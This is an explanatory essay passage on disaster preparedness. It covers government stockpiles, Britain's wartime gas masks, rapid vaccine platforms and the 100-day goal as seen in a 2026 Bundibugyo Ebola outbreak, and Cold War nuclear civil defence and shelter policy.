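The federal stockpile now concentrates on specialised products that are hard to buy elsewhere, as ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. Following a presidential order of March 2025, ASPR encourages states, cities and tribes to keep their own masks and other ordinary supplies. Its *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* offers them advice, planning tools and help with exercises.

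Local stocks are closer to the people who need them, but they are less efficient for local emergencies because a shared stock can serve whichever state is hit. This inefficiency matters less in a pandemic, when every state needs supplies at once, although the poorest states may then have the least. As of 2023, states also could not use the federal programme for extending shelf lives, so they might throw away medicines that the federal government would have kept.

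During COVID-19 and mpox, states were sometimes unsure how to request supplies. In July 2025 the health department issued a formal guide to which agency does what, according to GAO.

The government has also begun to store the active ingredients of common medicines, such as antibiotics and asthma drugs. The first ingredients went into a new reserve at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). Ingredients generally keep longer than finished medicines, but a factory still has to make them into medicines. The reserve is therefore more useful against a long interruption to imports than against a sudden attack.

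### Britain's gas masks

Before the Second World War, Britain expected German bombers to attack its cities with high explosives and probably poison gas. The Ministry of Health privately predicted 600,000 deaths in the first six months, according to Mortimer. A factory in Blackburn opened in 1937 to make half a million gas masks a week. At that rate, 38 million masks would take about a year and a half to make, so Britain had to start before war broke out.

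The British government planned to store gas masks properly and give everyone one within eight hours of an air raid, according to The Press' *Gas-Masks for Britons* (1938). It started handing them out in September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed close. People across the country queued to have theirs fitted on what became known as "Gas Mask Sunday". Some people, including babies, still had no suitable mask, according to *The Age of the Gas Mask*. By September 1939 nearly everyone had one, according to The National Archives' *War Gas*.

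Gas masks are unlikely to be the main reason German bombers never dropped gas on Britain. Germany did not bomb Soviet cities with gas either, though far fewer people there had masks. Britain's masks may still have played a part by making gas less effective. A comment on *Tuesday, 27 September 1938* (2008), a post on the history blog Airminded, argues that masks were cheap and worked well, so gas was less of a worry than bombs.

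Germany also had practical doubts about using gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for use when war began. Germany was also short of raw materials and was winning without gas. This explains its restraint in the early years better than in the later ones, when it was losing and had large stocks of nerve agents.

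Fear of retaliation explains the later years better. In February 1943 Churchill wrote that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would retaliate by "drenching the German cities with gas", as *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* recounts. The German army relied on horses to move its supplies and could not properly protect the animals from gas. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* reports that Hermann Göring, who had commanded the air force, gave this after the war as a reason for not using gas. The chemist Otto Ambros may also have led Hitler to overestimate the Allies' chemical weapons.

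Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, called Hitler's decision not to use sarin "a real mystery" in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017). Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation, though not a certain one. The masks probably strengthened the threat of retaliation, because a country whose people have masks can threaten to use gas with less fear of being gassed in return. Whether or not they influenced Hitler, the masks were a reasonable purchase for a government that expected gas attacks.

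### When the attacker can choose

Britain had prepared for the gases of the First World War, but the Allies did not know that Germany had developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which can kill through the skin as well as the lungs. A gas mask alone would have given only partial protection, and the Allies could not have stockpiled an antidote without knowing that the agents existed.

An attacker who knows what a stockpile contains can look for a weapon it doesn't cover. US law does not require the government to publish the contents, but its spending clearly shows an emphasis on smallpox and anthrax. The stockpile may still save many lives if the attacker's alternatives are less deadly. Suppose an attacker's deadliest weapon would kill 100,000 people and the next deadliest would kill 20,000. A perfect vaccine against the first would save 80,000 lives even if the attacker switched to the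 second, but only 5,000 if the second would kill 95,000.

Few attackers can choose freely among weapons, because making a new one takes skill, materials and time. The FBI concluded that an army scientist who already worked with anthrax sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Natural diseases do not change because of a stockpile, except that they become resistant to drugs that doctors use widely.

Stockpiles therefore work best against known threats that would do their harm before factories could respond, if a proven product keeps for years and can reach people in time. Smallpox vaccine and nerve-agent antidotes qualify, although antidotes must be stored near the people who might need them. An unfamiliar virus will usually require a vaccine made after the outbreak begins. Respirators are useful in the meantime, and they filter out many different germs, so an attacker would find it harder to get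 around a large stock of them than a stock of any one vaccine.

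## Preparing for unknown pathogens: vaccine platforms and the 100-day goal

Defenders cannot stockpile a vaccine against an unknown virus. The first warning of a new disease is usually a patient who already has it, which leaves no lead time. Defenders can still prepare faster if they have already built the capacity to make new vaccines quickly.

Suppose 100 viruses are equally likely to cause the next pandemic. A finished vaccine against one of them has a 1% chance of being the right one. A general capacity to make new vaccines might work for half of the viruses, but provide only 40% of the benefit of a finished vaccine because the doses would arrive later. On average, it would provide 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the benefit of having the right vaccine ready. If both cost the same, the finished vaccine is the better purchase only if its virus accounts for more than 20% of the risk.

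### How a vaccine platform works

A vaccine exposes the immune system to an antigen, a harmless piece of a pathogen, so that it recognises the pathogen later. Manufacturers traditionally grew each pathogen and then weakened or killed it, using a different process every time. With a vaccine platform, they keep the same process and change only the genetic instructions for the antigen.

An mRNA vaccine wraps the genetic instructions for an antigen in a tiny ball of fat. The recipient's cells read them and make the antigen for a few days. Different mRNA strands have much the same chemistry, so a factory can switch to a new vaccine with the same equipment and nearly the same ingredients. Oxford University's ChAdOx1 platform carries the instructions in a chimpanzee cold virus that can no longer multiply. The rVSV platform uses a livestock virus that carries another virus's surface protein in place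 of its own. Merck used it for Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus.

Developers who have made one vaccine on a platform already know a lot about the dose, common side effects and quality checks for the next one, but not whether it will protect anybody. Merck abandoned its rVSV vaccine against COVID-19 in January 2021 because volunteers' immune responses were too weak. CureVac's mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was only 48% effective in its main trial, although it used much the same antigen as the successful mRNA vaccines.

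### The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin large trials | 198 |
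| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial | 332 |

Design and manufacture took 65 days, about a fifth of the time to authorisation. Most of the rest went on testing the vaccines in people, even though the companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another. Governments also paid for production before anyone knew the results. Supply then took much longer, and a year after the first dose outside a trial, about 44% of the world's people had still not received a dose.

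The 326 days followed more than a decade of earlier work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change to mRNA stops cells from reacting to it as an invader. Since 2018 doctors had been using an approved drug delivered in tiny fat particles similar to those that carry the mRNA in the vaccines. By 2017 researchers working on MERS, another coronavirus, had found how to hold its spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both used the same method on the new virus's spike. A vaccine against a virus from a family that nobody had studied would have taken longer.

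### What the 100-day goal requires

In June 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the temporary body that tracks progress, sets out the targets in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026).

The largest test of the 100-day goal so far has been the major 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species of ebolavirus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May, so day 100 was 25 August.

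| | Target for day 100 | Bundibugyo on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Authorised for emergency use and ready for production at scale | Two in early safety trials |
| Treatments | A first treatment authorised for emergency use | Two in a trial that had enrolled 200 patients |
| Tests | Accurate rapid tests, approved for use beside the patient | Three approved for emergency use, none of them usable away from a hospital or laboratory |

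Most of the work has to happen before day 0. Researchers can't develop a vaccine for every virus, so they choose a prototype pathogen from each family. They find out which antigen works and take a vaccine through early human trials, so that they can adapt it if a related virus appears. MERS was the prototype for COVID-19. Researchers need to cover about 25 viral families, according to *100 Days Mission* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine development.

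A vaccine library stores antigen designs, laboratory materials, test data and sometimes small batches of vaccine. The library for Bundibugyo contained designs and blood samples from survivors of related viruses, but hardly any data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fastest platforms, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

Factories must be ready to switch products. An idle factory loses its staff and suppliers, so CEPI wants "warm-ready" factories that make other products between emergencies. In 2023 the European Union signed contracts worth up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses, or about 50 cents a dose each year. The Serum Institute of India, which already makes vaccines on the ChAdOx1 platform, needed only two weeks to make trial doses of the Bundibugyo vaccine once it had the materials.

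Funders can save more time by paying for doses before the trial results arrive. Suppose a batch costs $2 million and the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working. The funder wastes about $1.3 million on average, but when the vaccine works, people get it weeks earlier. In *The Race to Develop an Ebola Bundibugyo Vaccine*, Nicole Lurie of CEPI describes taking this risk in 2026 and asking developers to run animal tests alongside other work instead of finishing them first.

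Trial organisers can write a master protocol that leaves the vaccine and location blank, and have ethics committees review it in advance. A single trial can also test several vaccines against one comparison group. Testing three vaccines in separate trials, each with 1,000 vaccinated and 1,000 unvaccinated people, requires 6,000 volunteers, while a combined trial requires 4,000.

Regulators can agree in advance how much evidence from earlier vaccines on the same platform will count. According to CEPI, after the Omicron variant appeared, Moderna went from changing its vaccine to winning approval in nine weeks. That is close to a best case, since regulators already had records from hundreds of millions of doses against the same virus.

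Tests matter most at the start, because nobody can begin work on a vaccine until the virus is identified. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast* recounts that the common Ebola tests detected only the Zaire species and missed Bundibugyo at first. A test for several species would have detected it in the first sample.

Treatments are further behind than vaccines. The mission aimed to have two antiviral drugs for each high-risk viral family ready for larger trials by 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines*. In January 2026 the Secretariat still described the supply of candidate treatments as thin. No equivalent of CEPI exists to fund treatments.

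### How many lives a 100-day vaccine might have saved

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates what meeting the goal would have achieved in the last pandemic. It uses an existing model of the virus's spread, fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries, to simulate the pandemic with vaccines arriving within 100 days of the virus's identification.

If governments had kept their actual restrictions, earlier vaccines would have prevented 8.33 million more deaths (range 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 11.01 million with unlimited manufacturing and stronger health systems as well. If governments had instead lifted restrictions sooner as people got vaccinated, 5.76 million fewer people would have died, and countries would have spent a combined 12,600 fewer days under restrictions, about 70 per country.

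The narrow range reflects uncertainty within the model and excludes the chance that the vaccine would have failed or come late. If the mission had only a 30% chance of success, the expected saving would be about 2.5 million lives, which would still justify a very large budget. CEPI, which promotes the goal, helped fund the study.

*100 days mission*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, quotes Gregory Barnsley as saying that, as well as speeding up vaccine development, improving infrastructure and distributing vaccines more fairly would save lives.

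### Four days in Kampala

Ebola-like outbreaks show what a vaccine's state on day 0 is worth.

| Outbreak | State of the vaccine on day 0 | Days from declaration to first trial dose for people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Several early candidates, few doses in vials | No trial; doses arrived on day 79 |
| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | Tested for safety in people, doses in the United States | 9 |
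| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Tested for safety in people, doses in Kampala | 4 |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026 | Ervebo, licensed against another species | 164 |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026 | ChAdOx1 BDBV, not yet made for use in people | 199 |

In 2022 the first doses of Ebola vaccine reached Uganda after the last known patient had left hospital, too late for the planned trial. The planning was still useful when Ebola returned in 2025. DevelopmentAid's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches in Uganda* reports that research teams had trained for the earlier trial and needed only a refresher course. The first 2,160 doses were already in the capital, according to Healio's *Health officials launch Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda after outbreak* (2025). Uganda declared the new outbreak on 30 January, and the trial began four days later, on 3 February.

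Rwanda declared its first Marburg outbreak on 27 September 2024. The non-profit Sabin Vaccine Institute delivered about 700 vaccine doses eight days later. Vaccination started the next day, mainly with health workers, who made up most of the patients.

Neither trial could show whether its vaccine works. Rwanda had 66 confirmed cases, most of which occurred before vaccination could have had much effect, and the trial's first participants were all vaccinated immediately, which left no comparison group. Uganda had only 14 cases and four deaths, according to the vaccine's developer, IAVI (2025).

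Suppose 2% of unvaccinated contacts would fall ill and the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, we would expect 20 cases among the unvaccinated and four among the vaccinated. With 100 in each group, we would expect two cases among the unvaccinated and fewer than one among the vaccinated, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If doctors contain an outbreak quickly, there will be too few cases to show whether the vaccine works, so the next outbreak will begin with it still unproven, though doses can be ready.

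### Bundibugyo in 2026

Scientists have known about Bundibugyo virus since a 2007 outbreak in Uganda. *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) blames the lack of a vaccine on a failure to invest. Companies expected few customers, the same problem that Project BioShield addressed in the United States.

The DRC declared the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, and CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. A volunteer in Oxford received the first dose of ChAdOx1 BDBV on 24 July, 70 days after the declaration (New Vision, *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab*, 2026). Moderna's mRNA vaccine followed on 4 August. In the West African epidemic of 2014–16, reaching a first trial dose took more than twice as long, even though early work on a vaccine had already begun (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency,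 unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026).

The later stages were slower. The first person at risk in the DRC received ChAdOx1 BDBV on 30 November, another 129 days after the first volunteer. By then the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). *Ebola At 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) gives 5,515 cases for day 100, so more than half came afterwards. An effective vaccine on day 100 could have prevented many of those later cases.

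Ervebo's delay is harder to excuse, because the vaccine had already been developed and manufactured. WHO's advisers gave it low priority in May, then on 31 July recommended a trial after new data suggested that it might also work against Bundibugyo. The first shipment had reached the DRC by 25 August, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026). Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that the first dose was given on 26 October.

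Laboratories could have checked before the outbreak whether Ervebo produces antibodies against Bundibugyo. CEPI paid for four such studies only once the outbreak was under way. Doctors Without Borders' *MSF calls for broader access to ERVEBO vaccine during Ebola outbreak* argues for offering Ervebo more widely now. That would save lives if the vaccine protects against Bundibugyo, but it would be harder to find out whether it does, because there would be fewer unvaccinated people to compare with.

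Legal, security and funding problems caused some of the delay. Laboratories had survivors' blood samples but waited for agreements to move them across borders. Governments could negotiate those agreements between outbreaks at little cost. Fighting in the eastern DRC slowed everything, which is one reason the comparison with Kampala is not entirely fair. In August, CEPI still needed $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

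Uganda also had Bundibugyo cases in May and ended its outbreak by late August, before any vaccine was ready. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* credits the authorities' quick action. Lurie and Kelland acknowledge that case tracing and reporting in the DRC were too weak to support a vaccine rollout. A vaccine ready within 100 days would still have needed both, because the trial works by finding and vaccinating each patient's contacts.

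### Funding and the mRNA cancellations

Funding for research on COVID-19 products fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29%, according to the Secretariat's report. Only three vaccine candidates moved to a later stage of trials. The US government was the largest funder for ten of the 13 diseases tracked, so a change in US policy affects most of them.

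In August 2025, BARDA, the US agency that pays for medical countermeasures, cancelled 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable vaccine powder. Officials valued the cancelled work at $500 million, though the Secretariat thinks this was probably the contracts' maximum value. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against upper respiratory infections, and promised the money to other vaccine platforms.

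Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But the vaccines' main benefit was preventing deaths. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines of all types prevented 19.8 million deaths in a year.

The Bundibugyo response also suggests that platforms other than mRNA can be fast, since Oxford's vaccine reached a volunteer 11 days before Moderna's. That is a reason to keep several platforms. If each of two has an independent 50% chance of working against a new virus, having both raises the chance that at least one works to 75%. The US State Department has since helped fund CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which includes Moderna's vaccine. Moderna is now also testing the vaccine on 224 volunteers in Uganda, according to Euronews' *Uganda begins Africa's first mRNA Ebola vaccine trial*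 (2026).

Poor countries may still have to wait for vaccines. Watson and colleagues found that the COVID-19 vaccines prevented far fewer deaths in low-income countries, many of which did not get enough doses for even 20% of their people. Supporters of the 100-day goal reply that it includes factories in more regions and contracts that guarantee access. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of vaccine for Bundibugyo before there is proof that they work, so supply should not be the first obstacle this time.

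### What a faster trial leaves out

A large vaccine trial can finish only when enough volunteers have caught the disease. If 15,000 people receive a placebo and one in 200 falls ill each month, it takes two months to reach 150 cases. If the disease is ten times rarer, it takes 20 months. In 2020 the US regulator also wanted at least two months of safety records after the last dose for half of the participants. With two doses four weeks apart, that takes about three months. Adding the 65 days before the first injection brings the total to over 150 days, even if recruiting takes no time.

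The 100-day goal therefore depends on regulators authorising a vaccine before such a trial is complete. They would have to rely on immune responses, early results and the platform's record.

Rare side effects are the main danger. If none of 30,000 vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. In Britain, the ChAdOx1 vaccine against COVID-19 caused dangerous blood clots in roughly 15 of every million people after a first dose, which the trials were too small to reveal.

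Whether the risk is acceptable depends on who gets the vaccine. Suppose 1% of an Ebola patient's contacts catch the virus and half of those die. That is 5,000 deaths per million contacts, so even a modestly effective vaccine would prevent far more deaths than 15 clots could cause. For healthy young people facing a milder disease, regulators should wait longer before authorising a vaccine. They can authorise it first for the people in most danger and continue the trial with everyone else.

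Some pathogens may defeat every vaccine platform. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for about 40 years without success, because the virus changes constantly and hides in the body's cells, and spare factory capacity would not make one possible in 100 days. Tests, treatments and respirators are the fallback against a new virus of this kind, which makes the weak funding for tests and treatments more worrying.

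### Risks from the research

Work on dangerous pathogens can also cause the outbreaks it is meant to prevent. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped, probably through leaking drains, from a site at Pirbright in Surrey where a government institute studied the disease and a company made vaccines against it. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

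A research programme that halved the deaths in each pandemic would do more harm than good if it more than doubled the number of pandemics. No vaccine programme is likely to be that dangerous as a whole, but some experiments add a lot of risk and do little to speed up vaccine development, and funders can refuse to pay for those. CEPI wants oversight of laboratory safety and security to accompany its investment in platforms. The platforms also reduce the risk, because a factory that works from a genetic sequence never needs the live virus. Researchers still need the live virus for some animal tests, but they can confine those to a few high-security laboratories.

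## Civil defence against nuclear attack

A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour, so protection had to be in place before the launch. Cold War governments had decades to prepare, but they disagreed about whether any shelters or plans they could afford would make much difference, and whether preparing might make war more likely.

### Blast and fallout

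Close to a nuclear explosion, blast does most of the damage. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Senate, lists blast pressure by distance for a one-megaton bomb (equal to a million tons of TNT) exploding 2,400 metres above the ground. It measures blast in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure.

| Distance | Blast pressure | Typical effect |
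|---|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 20 psi | Levels reinforced concrete buildings |
| 4.8 km | 10 psi | Collapses most factories and offices |
| 7.0 km | 5 psi | Destroys ordinary houses |
| 9.5 km | 3 psi | Badly damages houses; the wind can kill people outdoors |
| 18.6 km | 1 psi | Breaks windows and injures people with flying glass |

These distances grow only with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so a bomb has to be eight times as powerful to wreck houses twice as far away. Several small bombs therefore destroy a larger area than one big bomb with the same total energy. The study estimated that ten 40-kiloton bombs, with less than half the total energy of a single one-megaton bomb, would kill slightly more people in Leningrad.

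Fallout can kill people much further away. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and makes it radioactive, and the wind may carry the dust for hundreds of kilometres. The radiation is intense at first but fades quickly, falling to about a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A reading of 1,000 units one hour after the explosion falls to 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. By that rule, someone who stayed outdoors for the full two weeks would receive nearly four-fifths of the dose in the first two days.

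Any heavy material blocks some of this radiation. About 30 centimetres of concrete or 46 centimetres of earth cuts it to a tenth. A dose of 450 rem in a short time kills about half of those exposed. In the study's example, a person in the open would receive 4,000 rem in a week. An ordinary basement would reduce that dose to 400 rem, and another 46 centimetres of earth against the windows and exposed walls would reduce it to 40 rem, which causes no immediate illness but slightly raises the risk of cancer.

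### Shelters, evacuation and food

A blast shelter has to withstand the pressure and keep out heat, smoke and radiation. For Detroit, the study estimated that a one-megaton bomb exploding on the ground at night, without warning, would kill about 220,000 people. About 70,000 of them would be within 2.7 kilometres of the explosion, where the pressure would exceed 12 psi. If everyone were in a shelter able to withstand 12 psi, the blast would kill only about those 70,000, though fires and fallout would kill some of the other 150,000.

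Stronger shelters also force the attacker to compromise. To crush shelters built for 40 or 50 psi, a bomb has to explode lower down, where it destroys houses over a smaller area. The study's figures suggest that a one-megaton bomb destroys houses over about 155 square kilometres if it explodes at 2,400 metres, but over only about 60 square kilometres if it explodes on the ground.

A fallout shelter needs thick walls, water, food, ventilation and toilets for stays of a few days to more than a month. It gives little protection from blast. Evacuation moves people away from likely targets. It costs little in peacetime, but it takes days, and evacuees still need fallout shelters when they arrive. According to the study, the crowded corridor from Boston to Washington probably could not be evacuated.

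Survivors would need food until farms and transport recovered. Fallout from an attack between October and January would do little harm to American crops, because the radiation would have faded by planting time. An attack between April and June could kill the whole crop, so food stocks would have to last until the following year's harvest.

### The American programme

In the early 1950s American officials planned to evacuate cities during the few hours between a radar warning and the arrival of Soviet bombers. Hydrogen bombs undermined this plan, because people would have to travel much further and might drive into fallout. Long-range missiles then cut the warning from hours to minutes. Each of these weapons arrived before the government had prepared for the previous one.

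In 1957 the Security Resources Panel, a group of specialists, sent President Eisenhower its *Report to the President*, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first director. The report gave the highest priority to protecting America's bombers and missiles, since preventing a war would protect cities best. It ranked fallout shelters for the whole country somewhat lower, though the panel found no other defence likely to save more lives for the same money. The shelters would have cost $22.5 billion, or about $130 for each American, when the country was spending around $40 billion a year on its military.

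Eisenhower's advisers were doubtful. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that shelters would take money from foreign aid and make allies think the United States was withdrawing into a "Fortress America". He also complained that civil defence proposals kept changing, so the current ones might be out of date within a few years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that another official, Gordon Gray, was deeply concerned that the panel wanted fallout shelters first and blast shelters later. This order would have left people in target cities with little protection from the blast. Eisenhower did not adopt the programme.

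President Kennedy tried again in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. He wanted to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings, subsidise shelters in new ones, and build separate shelters where there were too few. The government also urged families to build their own. Congress approved only finding and stocking the existing space. Officials had marked about 118,000 buildings by 1971. The supplies later expired, and the government planned to replace them only in a crisis.

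In the mid-1970s planners returned to evacuation, now called "crisis relocation". They now expected to move people during several days of rising tension rather than after a radar warning. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a civil defence programme costing $4.2 billion over seven years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*. Congress provided much less, many local governments refused to take part, and officials gave up the relocation plans in the mid-1980s.

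### Four countries compared

| Country | Yearly spending | Spending per person | Shelter coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1976 | 400 million roubles, or $2 billion to copy in the United States | About $8 at the cost of copying it | Blast shelters for 10–20% of city dwellers |
| United States, 1977 | Under $100 million | Under 50 cents | Enough fallout space on paper, mostly unstocked |
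| Britain, 1980 | About £27 million | About 50p | Almost no public shelters |
| Switzerland, 2006 | 167 million francs | About 22 francs | More places than people |

The Soviet and American figures come from the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977). About three-quarters of the $2 billion was for personnel, according to the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*. Because American workers earned far more than Soviet ones, the $2 billion overstates what the Soviet Union gave up.

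American analysts also overestimated how fast the Soviet programme would grow. In 1977 they expected shelters for 15–30% of the urban population by 1985. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimated the share at 11.2% in 1984 and projected only 11.5% by 1994. The Soviet Union would still have had to evacuate about 92 million people from 331 cities.

Britain relied mainly on advice to the public. A secret government study in 1955 estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would kill 12 million people in Britain. The government disbanded its volunteer Civil Defence Corps in 1968, and in 1980 it published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how families could build a refuge at home from doors and bags of earth.

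Switzerland achieved much better coverage with a law that, since the 1960s, has required owners of most new homes to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. An ordinary Swiss shelter must withstand about 14.5 psi, slightly more than the pressure assumed in the Detroit example. Building owners paid most of the cost. Full coverage took about four decades because shelters were added only as new buildings went up.

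### Whether anything helps in an all-out attack

Many doctors and scientists argued that civil defence was futile, and their best evidence was the shortage of hospital beds for burn victims. A single large bomb could cause more than 10,000 severe burn cases, but in the late 1970s the entire United States had specialised beds for only 1,000 to 2,000.

Estimates of deaths are more mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment compared three official studies of a hypothetical Soviet attack using thousands of warheads against American military and economic targets. The United States had about 220 million people at the time.

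| Study | No civil defence | People use shelters near home | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 1977; all bombs explode on the ground | 155–165 million dead | 110–145 million | 40–55 million |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, 1978; half explode on the ground | 122 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; about 60% explode in the air | 105–131 million | 76–85 million | No figure |

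Existing shelters would have saved 20 million lives, but at least 76 million people would still have died. Evacuation does much better in these studies because the studies assume several days' warning and good protection from fallout in the countryside. The figures cover only the first 30 days, so they leave out later deaths from untreated injuries, hunger or cold.

Fallout shelters in target cities would save relatively few people. In attacks that include economic targets, the immediate effects of the explosions cause at least 80% of the deaths, according to the study reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Protection that lets city dwellers survive the blast is usually enough for the fallout as well.

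### How much shelters help in smaller attacks

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that people should distinguish between degrees of catastrophe. He thought the United States might recover economically in ten years if 20 million people died, but would need a century if 160 million did. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who led civil defence research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that shelters could save a large share of the population. The laboratory later found in tests that families given tools and instructions could build an adequate fallout shelter in 24 to 36 hours.

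An attack limited to missile silos is a good test of shelters, because most silos are far from cities and fallout would cause most of the deaths. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that an American attack on Soviet silos would kill 6.0 to 27.7 million people if 10% of city dwellers were in shelters, and 3.7 to 13.5 million if 90% were. Sheltering 90% instead of 10% would therefore prevent roughly 40–50% of the deaths. A similar attack on the United States might kill up to 20 million people without extra shelters, and over a million even in the best case.

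These results support Kahn and Wigner on saving lives, although frozen or muddy ground could prevent people from digging shelters in time. Kahn's recovery times have much less support. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could calculate whether production would recover before stocks ran out.

The estimates are also easy to manipulate. In the mid-1970s the Defense Department gave the Senate surprisingly low casualty figures for a limited nuclear war. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed them and found some of their assumptions unreasonable, according to AIP's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*.

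### What the CIA thought Soviet preparations would achieve

According to the National Security Council memo, American intelligence agencies expected the result of a strike by 2,200 American warheads on Soviet economic targets to depend mainly on how much time the Soviet Union had to carry out its civil defence plans.

| Time to prepare | Soviet deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
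| Under 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

The CIA published a version of this analysis in July 1978. It estimated that the worst attack could kill or injure well over 100 million people, and that a week of preparation could reduce this to the "low tens of millions". Agency officials had hesitated to publish it. The CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), an internal memo, warns that newspapers might pick out the figure of 20 million casualties and ignore the caveats.

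That December the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published a much gloomier assessment. It estimated that 25 to 35 million Soviet citizens would die even after an evacuation, or about 50 million if the United States aimed at the evacuees. If the United States also used its reserve warheads and exploded them on the ground, 70 to 85 million might die.

Much of this disagreement is about what the United States would target. The intelligence agencies assumed attacks on economic targets, which people could escape by leaving the cities. The arms control agency also considered attacks aimed at the evacuees themselves, and it assumed that a third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout. Protection made a large difference in a Boeing study, which estimated that about 4% of the population would die if city dwellers walked for a day and dug shelters, compared with 27%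 if they did not dig.

### Whether protection looks like preparation to attack

Another objection is that civil defence makes war more likely. If one country empties its cities during a crisis, its opponent may take this as preparation for an attack and decide to strike first. The CIA thought Soviet leaders would be reluctant to evacuate unless they considered nuclear attack very likely, partly because they probably feared provoking an American first strike. It also thought they might try to disguise the early stages, for example by sending children away as if to summer camp.

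The Heritage Foundation replied that the real danger was unequal protection. If Soviet citizens had protection and Americans did not, Soviet leaders might expect to fare better in a war and so take greater risks. But the 1977 intelligence study concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in their civil defence, and that it would not embolden them to risk a nuclear war.

The objection is therefore strong against a sudden evacuation by a country with nuclear weapons, but weak against shelters built gradually. Switzerland's basement shelters gave no sign of an imminent attack, and the country had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can reduce the danger by building its shelters in peacetime, though its opponent may respond by building more warheads.

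### When an extra warhead costs less than the shelters

About 1.3 million people lived within 12 kilometres of the explosion in the Detroit example. If blast shelters cost $500 a person, protecting them all would cost $660 million and prevent about 150,000 deaths. The attacker could then aim two more bombs at other parts of the city and kill roughly as many people as before. If each extra bomb cost $20 million, the attacker would spend $40 million to offset $660 million of shelters. The shelters would have to cost less than about $30 a person to be cheaper than the extra bombs.

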